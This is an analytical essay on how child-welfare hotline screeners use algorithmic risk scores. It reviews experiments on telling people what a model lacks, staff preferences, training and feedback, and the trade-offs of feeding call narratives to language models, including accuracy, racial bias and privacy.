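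Repeated notices did change how people reached their guesses. The researchers tried to reconstruct each guess from the model's price and the three facts it lacked, and the average squared error of these reconstructions fell by almost half when people saw the notice with every house. The drop came entirely from people who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. Without repeated notices, such people seem to have relied less on the model and more on their own reading of the facts. One of them, who had seen the notice once, wrote that the predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", partly because the model lacked information. Another, who saw the notice every time, came close to following Bayes' rule by starting from the model's price, assuming that it reflected average bathrooms and finish, and adjusting it for the real ones.

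Among people with less experience, those who saw the notice only once were less accurate than those who never saw it. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice made them trust the model less without helping them correct it. The effect was small and barely significant. It is probably also less certain than it looks, because each person made 12 guesses and the analysis allowed for differences between houses but not between people.

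Still, a single warning is roughly what staff in Douglas County got in their training.

### Why a hotline may be different

The notices may have added little to what participants learned on their own. People in all three groups learned to use the bathrooms and the finish, and 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the missing facts when they explained their guesses. They had only eight facts to consider and 12 true prices to learn from. Screeners face hundreds of data elements and get almost no feedback, so Holstein and colleagues think a notice could help more at a hotline.

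A notice could also do more damage in real screening. Participants who adjusted too much in the practice round found out immediately, but a screener who responded to a notice by trusting the score too little might continue doing so for years.

The missing facts were also unusually easy to use, because participants saw the correct value of each one in a table. A screener, by contrast, has to judge whether the caller is right and what a vague remark means. Holstein and colleagues warn that drawing attention to subjective impressions like these could worsen existing biases, since people may read someone's emotional state less accurately if they don't share that person's background.

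Adding a missing fact to a model can leave its predictions almost unchanged. The type of heating predicted prices well by itself, but giving it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the other facts already reflected most of it. Telling people that the model lacks such a fact can lead them to count it twice. Participants did not seem to do this, but 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, which made it easy to see that heating mattered little. At a hotline, developers usually can't test which details of a call are redundant, because those details aren't in the data.

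Finally, participants risked only a $6 bonus, and guessing too high was no worse than guessing too low. Screeners may worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary visit, so a reminder that the model lacks information might lead them to investigate more families without making them better at choosing which ones.

### Results from other fields

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found a clearer benefit from telling people what information an algorithm lacks. Participants in their online experiments predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had useful information that it lacked. This habit increased their errors by 20% to 61%.

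A screener who always settles halfway between their own estimate and the model's can give the model too much weight in some cases and too little in others. Suppose the screener thinks a child has a 40% chance of removal and the model's estimate is 10%, so the screener settles on 25%. If the 40% comes from a credible threat that the caller has just described, 25% may be too low. If it comes from reading the same records as the model, the screener has little reason to move away from 10%.

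Telling participants which facts the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%, even when they could not see how it used them. In another experiment, the researchers tried to stop people averaging and get them to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm. That reduced errors by 34%. Advice on what to do with a missing fact may be more useful than a list of missing facts. The advice to screeners could be as simple as starting from the percentage and changing it only for something the records don't show.

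People who know what information an AI system lacks can still be swayed too much by its advice. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people recruited online played hiring managers. For the first 20 applicants, the participants and an AI system saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. Participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, and like screeners, they never learned whether they were right.

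People used the extra rating and agreed with the AI less often, but their agreement fell less if they could read the AI's reasoning. With the extra rating, people who saw only the recommendation agreed with it 77% of the time, compared with about 82% for those who also saw the reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning and by 15.0 points with the longest version of the reasoning. This difference may be partly because the reasoning had already slightly improved people's decisions in the first half, leaving less room to improve. Everyone knew about the information gap, so the experiment cannot show how much telling them about it helped.

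Risk scores come without an explanation, but many screeners want one. Adding one could make staff too willing to accept the score, even if the agency also lists the information the model lacks.

Professionals can make the opposite mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, which found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and overlooked how much the two overlapped. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, but not both. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions mainly because they overrated their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI.

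If screeners resemble the radiologists, they already give their own information too much weight, and a notice about what the model lacks could make this worse. A reminder of how much of the family's history the score includes would help them more. If they resemble the hiring managers, they need encouragement to use what they know. An agency would have to find out which mistake its screeners make before it could write a useful notice.

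### What Allegheny's staff wanted to see

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 Allegheny County call screeners and supervisors ten ideas for changing the county's tool. They presented most of the ideas as sketches, and not everyone saw all ten.

| Idea | Staff who found it at least somewhat helpful |
|---|---|
| Let workers change which facts or people the score counts | 8 of 8 |
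| List what the score used beside what it could not use | 6 of 8 |
| Point out facts the worker may have overlooked | 6 of 7 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

The second idea is closest to the notices in the house experiment. One supervisor expected it to provide better grounds for an override, since the facts behind a high score might be irrelevant to the current referral. Staff wanted to know which facts the model used, how much each one counted, and the details behind it. For example, one screener pointed out that a mother's fourth referral might concern the same incident as the first three.

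*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyses mathematically how software should choose which facts to highlight. If people take each highlighted fact at face value, simple selection methods work nearly as well as the best possible one. If people also consider why the software chose a fact, the best methods are more complicated and may confuse anyone who does not consider the reason. For example, a screener may assume that a father's jail record was highlighted because it explains the score, when the software highlighted it only because it was unusual.

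Staff were most enthusiastic about changing the model's inputs. One supervisor wanted to discount a ten-year-old jail term for a father who had since become "a productive citizen". But removing whatever looks unfair could discard much of what the score adds. Two screeners worried at first that they might make biased changes. Staff proposed showing supervisors both the original and the changed score, and requiring workers to explain each change in writing.

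Some staff also liked the idea of a warning when a case was unusual or data were missing. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health diagnoses who had a low score because the child had been treated in another county. The agency had to screen that referral in. Software cannot detect that a record it never received is missing, but the display could include a reminder that the score leaves out treatment in other counties.

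Staff disagreed about whether seeing similar past cases would help. Some thought it would make decisions more consistent, but one supervisor objected, "It's not this case." The Colorado screeners in *Sibyl* feared such comparisons would lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies, so the researchers left them out of the decision tool. County officials thought the comparisons could still help them investigate odd predictions afterwards.

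These are opinions about sketches. Kawakami and colleagues did not build working versions or test whether they improved decisions.

### Practice instead of notices

Screeners might learn when to rely on a score by practising on cases where no real family is affected. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised online experiment in which novices made child maltreatment screening decisions with AI assistance. They use "critical use" to mean judging a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks.

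After many quick practice decisions, the novices' disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they had used the case narratives, which the model did not have, to learn when to rely on it.

Practice can therefore teach people to use the narrative, but deciding as experienced workers do does not necessarily make them right. Novices who learn to disagree with the AI in the same way may also become more inclined to investigate, as *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found Allegheny's senior screeners were. An agency could test for this by checking whether trained screeners choose different families to investigate or just choose more families.

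### Learning what a detail is worth

Participants in the house experiment learned the right answer after each attempt, but screeners almost never do. When screeners hear nothing more about a closed referral, they can easily take that as a sign that the child is safe.

Telling screeners what happened to the families that investigators visited would only partly solve this, because of the selective labels problem. A screener who sends an investigator whenever a caller mentions a certain worrying detail never learns how such children fare without a visit.

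Even with complete feedback, one screener would learn slowly. The regular screeners in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* each handled roughly 240 referrals a year. If about one referral in 20 has a score of 15, each screener sees 12 of those a year. The invented detail that raised the chance of removal from 14% to 39% would come up in about two of them, and the outcome could take two years to appear. The whole office would see about 60 such referrals a year, enough to estimate within a few years how much the detail changes the chance of removal.

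Allegheny's staff disagreed about whether they wanted feedback. Some hoped to learn from their mistakes and discover their biases. One screener already kept a list of cases to look up later, but said the outcomes did not affect future decisions because so much else could influence those outcomes. A supervisor said, "once it leaves the call center, I'm done with it." Both feared that managers would use feedback to monitor them, even though the researchers had asked them to imagine that nobody else would see it.

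They also disagreed about what should count as a good result. One screener said removal is usually the harshest thing the agency does but is sometimes the right outcome in a severe case. A supervisor suggested counting only removals and new referrals within 90 days, because later ones may be unrelated to the screening decision. That would be fairer to screeners, but it would exclude most of the two-year period the model covers.

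Giving feedback to the whole office could avoid some of these problems. The county could record a few details from each call, then report how often children whose calls included a given detail later went to hospital with injuries, compared with children who had similar scores but whose calls lacked that detail. It could report screened-out children separately so that the effects of investigations would not distort the comparison. Screeners would learn more from these figures than from their own few cases, and managers could not use them to single anyone out.

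## Should the model be given the allegation as well?

Notices, practice and feedback are meant to help screeners make better use of an incomplete score. An agency could instead give the model more of what the caller said. Allegheny added broad allegation categories to its model in 2018, and a language model could now turn the whole written account into inputs. Whether this would help depends on how much the text improves prediction and on how screeners use a score that already reflects the call.

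### The case for adding the call

A team's estimate accounts for a loaded gun only if someone notices it in the summary, knows that the score omits it, and gives it roughly the right weight. Some screeners do this better than others. A model that used the narrative would give the gun the same weight at every meeting, and developers could estimate that weight from thousands of old calls.

Including the allegation would also make the score reflect the call more closely. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would no longer get a low score that caseworkers have to ignore. But caseworkers would still have to decide whether the alleged conduct counts as abuse or neglect, because the model predicts removal.

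The narrative could also reduce the selective labels problem, because the model could compare alarming calls with other alarming calls. Developers would still learn little about the less alarming calls that screeners nearly always close.

### The case for leaving it out

Grimon and Mills accept that richer data might let an algorithm choose better than the teams in their trial, but they argue for a narrow model. Leaving current concerns out of the Colorado model made it easier to build, and they think it also reminded workers that their own diligence and expertise mattered. More broadly, they argue that people who keep the final say need some area where they clearly know more than the tool. This gives workers a reason to study the call closely and a fair idea of when to set the score aside. They add that a narrow model must still predict well, as theirs did.

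A narrow model is also easier to understand. A rule that the score covers the past and screeners cover the call is much easier to remember than a list of 14 flags. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly told Grimon and Mills that the tool summarised history and did not cover every kind of future risk. Allegheny's screeners, whose model included some facts about the allegation, disagreed about whether it included any.

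That rule also helps prevent double counting. A screener who knows that the score excludes today's allegations can adjust for a new threat without knowing the formula. Double counting can still happen, because callers also describe the past, which the score already covers.

No field trial has compared a narrow score with one that includes the allegation. The good results in Grimon and Mills' county therefore show that a narrow model can work, but not that it worked because it was narrow. Allegheny's switch from one design to the other doesn't settle the question either, because it happened within a few months of the fix to the software fault. An agency could run a cleaner test by calculating both scores for every referral and randomly choosing which one the team sees.

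### How much do written notes improve prediction?

Field, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, added text to a screening model in an unnamed US county. They trained models to predict removal within two years, using referrals the county had investigated between 2010 and 2014. One model had 818 facts from administrative records. Another also had 1,000 words from notes workers had written about the child over the previous year. The notes came from earlier referrals and cases, so the experiment tested adding more of the family's history, not the content of the new call.

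| | Records only | Records and notes |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all children | 0.758 | 0.763 |
| AUC, children with notes | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| Removed children the model failed to flag, among those with notes | 40.5% | 29.8% |
| Other children the model flagged, among those with notes | 31.8% | 40.3% |

The notes helped a little. Fewer than a third of the children had any, which limited the overall gain. Even among children with notes, much of the change came from the model raising almost all of their scores, whether or not a court later removed the child.

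Both models flagged the same share of all children, the top 25%, so extra flags for children with notes meant fewer flags for children without them. Adding text hardly changed the share of removals missed across the whole sample, so the model with text must have missed more removals among children without notes. A county that added text in this way would mostly have shifted its attention towards families it had already written about.

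This is weak evidence about what text could add now, because the researchers' best model counted words. Word counts cannot distinguish "father drinks every night" from "mother denies that father drinks". Current language models are far better at telling such statements apart.

Field and colleagues found little sign that the notes worsened racial gaps in the predictions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the model flagged fell slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The results for children with notes are less reassuring. Among those not removed by a court, the model already flagged Black children more often than white children, and adding the notes widened that gap from 2.7 to 6.2 points. The model also became better at catching removals of Black children relative to removals of white children.

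Moon, Saxena and colleagues had less success with notes in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024). They studied families who were already receiving services from an agency in the Midwest, and tried to predict whether children would return to their birth parents. The best model built on standard risk questionnaires was right 86.4% of the time, but found only 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not return. A model built only on topics in caseworkers' notes found 35.7% of these cases, which is still fewer than the half that flipping a coin would have found.

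They concluded that neither source predicted the outcome, though the notes contained details about relationships and events that the questionnaires lacked. The samples were very small, with 277 families for the notes model and 145 for the questionnaire model, so the test cases probably included only a handful of children who did not go home. The notes also covered months of work with a family, so the study is a poor guide to what a ten-minute call could add.

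*What do child maltreatment reports to Child Protective Services tell us* (2023), a study of 2,724 hotline reports to a county in the southeastern United States, gives a different reason for caution. Researchers coded the report narratives for the type of maltreatment, more specific facts about it, and contributing factors such as a caregiver's drug use, which appeared in 20.6% of reports. None of these differed substantially between the reports that the agency screened in and those it screened out, although the type of reporter and the child's age did differ.

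Screeners may have been responding to how serious and believable each account was, which such codes can easily miss. In more than 40% of the reports, for example, someone had used physical force on the child without causing an injury, which could mean a slap on the hand or a near miss with a belt. Or screeners may have paid too little attention to what callers said. Comparing the codes with later harm, instead of with screeners' decisions, would help show which explanation is right.

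### What can language models extract?

Language models can already pick out many of the facts a wider model would need. Perron, Stoll and colleagues' *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) used a model to identify which drugs appeared in investigation summaries from a Midwestern state. The model was open and, with 20 billion parameters, small enough to run on an agency's own computer. A human reviewer then checked 100 records for each of seven kinds of substance the model had reported.

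The reviewer confirmed all of the model's reports of alcohol and opioids, 99% for cannabis and stimulants, and 92% for sedatives. The model did badly on two rarer categories, with only 56% of its reports correct for hallucinogens and 35% for inhalants. In one record it listed inhalants because of a phrase about tubes for "inhaling or snorting drugs", though the drugs were cocaine and heroin. In another it misinterpreted a mention of acid, which was used to prepare crack cocaine, as LSD.

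Running the same model twice on about 15,000 records gave the same answer about stimulants 92.1% of the time. That is consistent enough for tracking trends across a state, but at a hotline, a score could change when a screener reruns the tool without any new information. Allegheny's staff already distrusted their tool when this seemed to happen.

Perron and colleagues also summarise earlier work. In 2024, four open models detected substance-related problems with F1 scores of 89% to 95%. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A 2026 study found almost perfect agreement between model and human reviewers on whether a narrative mentioned firearms, and somewhat less on domestic violence, which is harder to define. In a 2025 study, a model was more consistent in sorting narratives by type of maltreatment than human reviewers were with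 each other.

Speed should not be an obstacle to giving the model the allegation. In *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling*, a model with only 3 billion parameters labelled signs of abuse in counselling text with about 91% accuracy, taking roughly four seconds per label. Always answering "no abuse" would have been right 53% of the time.

Most of these tests used text that professionals wrote after visiting a family, such as investigation summaries, which may contain a drug test result. A hotline report may contain only a neighbour's suspicion. The tests also measure whether a model finds information in the text, which it can do perfectly without judging danger any better. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at a large Canadian agency. Language models there could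 help track whether families were making progress towards agreed goals, but they failed on cases that needed a trained social worker's judgement, which were the cases where staff most wanted help.

An agency could use a language model only to find facts and let screeners weigh them. This may not be the safer choice, because Field and colleagues found clearer racial bias in tools that extract information than in risk prediction. One common program found 73% of white clients' first names in case notes and 61% of Black clients'. The best programs found more than 95% of both, with a gap of under two points. If a tool misses a grandmother's name, a worker may overlook someone who could have taken the child in.

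### What the text leaves out

The written narrative is already selective, because a hotline worker chooses which questions to ask and what to write down. Lukmanjaya, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives*, warn that caseworkers may leave out events or describe them inconsistently, which can lead a model to the wrong conclusions. If the worker never asks whether the gun safe was locked, the model has no more information about the safe than the screening team does.

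A model could also learn to treat word choice as a sign of danger. Field and colleagues found that "whooped" was more common in notes about Black families, while other notes tended to use "spanked", partly because workers quoted the people they had interviewed. General-purpose measures of emotional tone have a related weakness. Goodwin, Wilson and colleagues (2022) studied the language of intake reports in *Text mining and the examination of language used to report child maltreatment* and recommended a dictionary made specifically for child welfare.

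Transcribing calls automatically would remove the note-taker's choice of what to record, but developers would still have to choose what the model should learn from the transcripts. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), which tested language models on helpline transcripts, cautions that at best such a model "reproduces operator judgement, including its mistakes". A child welfare model trained to copy screeners' decisions would have the same limit. Training it on removals instead would avoid that limit but bring back the problems with using removal as the outcome.

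False reports would also affect the score immediately, instead of only raising the count of past referrals on the next call. In the earlier example, a worrying detail has a likelihood ratio of 4 when a reliable caller mentions it and 1.6 when an angry former partner does. A model that cannot distinguish the two callers would learn a ratio in between, which is too low for the reliable caller and too high for the former partner. Adding the type of reporter would help, but a label such as "relative" does not reveal a custody dispute.

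The more serious danger is that the score could seem to confirm a caller's lie. A team that hears an alarming allegation and then sees a score of 19 may take the score as independent support, even though the allegation produced it. A model that isn't given the allegation cannot mislead a team in this way on the first call.

### Keeping the narratives private

Hotline narratives contain some of the most sensitive information a government holds, often about people who don't know that anyone has reported them. Lukmanjaya and colleagues list leaks and hidden malicious code among the risks of using language models on such text. They recommend removing names and running models offline. These measures suit research, but live screening requires matching each call to a family's records, so an agency could remove the names only after that step.

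Privacy was also why the implementing partner in Grimon and Mills' county kept all the processing on state servers, which never receive the text of new referrals. Small language models might allow the text to be used without sending it to those servers. The one that Perron and colleagues tested ran on two graphics cards, and no records left the premises. A county could run a similar model where it already keeps its narratives and send the state server only a few codes, such as "firearm mentioned". This would expose much less than sending the full text, but it would also discard most of the context, leaving the risk model with a longer version of Allegheny's list of flags.

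### The screener's job when the score includes the call

Adding the narrative to the model would change which of a screener's habits help and which do harm. Of the 1,000 children in the earlier example who scored 15, 142 had a worrying detail in the call. A model without the call gives all 1,000 a 14% chance of removal. A model that includes it gives 39% to the children with the detail and 10% to the rest. The table shows the average squared error (lower is better) when a screener accepts the model's percentage and when the screener adjusts it up or down for the detail.

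| What the screener does | Score without the call | Score that includes the call |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the percentage | 0.120 | 0.110 |
| Adjusts it for the detail | 0.110 | 0.126 |

The wider model is no more accurate here than a skilled screener using the narrow one. Its advantage is that an unskilled screener can get the same result by leaving the score unadjusted. But a screener who keeps adjusting the score, as the narrow model required, does worse than they would by using either model's score alone. A county that switched from the narrow model to the wider one would have to train its staff to stop making adjustments it had previously encouraged.

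Screeners could still ask the caller another question, notice that a story has changed since last week, or recognise a custody dispute. They would also still have to decide whether the allegation meets the legal standard and whether a visit would do any good. But they would lose the simplest reason for an override, which is that the score does not take the call into account. They would instead have to explain what the written account had missed or why it should not be believed, which is harder to do in a few minutes.

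If the score already takes the call into account, some screeners might stop listening closely to the narrative because it seems like duplicated effort. Grimon and Mills' design is meant to prevent this loss of attention. Haim and Vaithianathan think a tool is less likely to end up effectively making the decision when a group discusses every referral, but a screener working alone through a queue of calls doesn't have that protection.

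An agency could avoid part of the problem by showing two percentages, one from the records alone and one that also includes the call. A team that saw 14% and 39% would know how much the caller's account had added, and could lower its estimate towards 14% if it thought the caller was lying. It would also know not to count the caller's account a second time. However, the team would have to interpret a second number in a short meeting, and teams in Colorado seem to have ignored the one percentage they already had.
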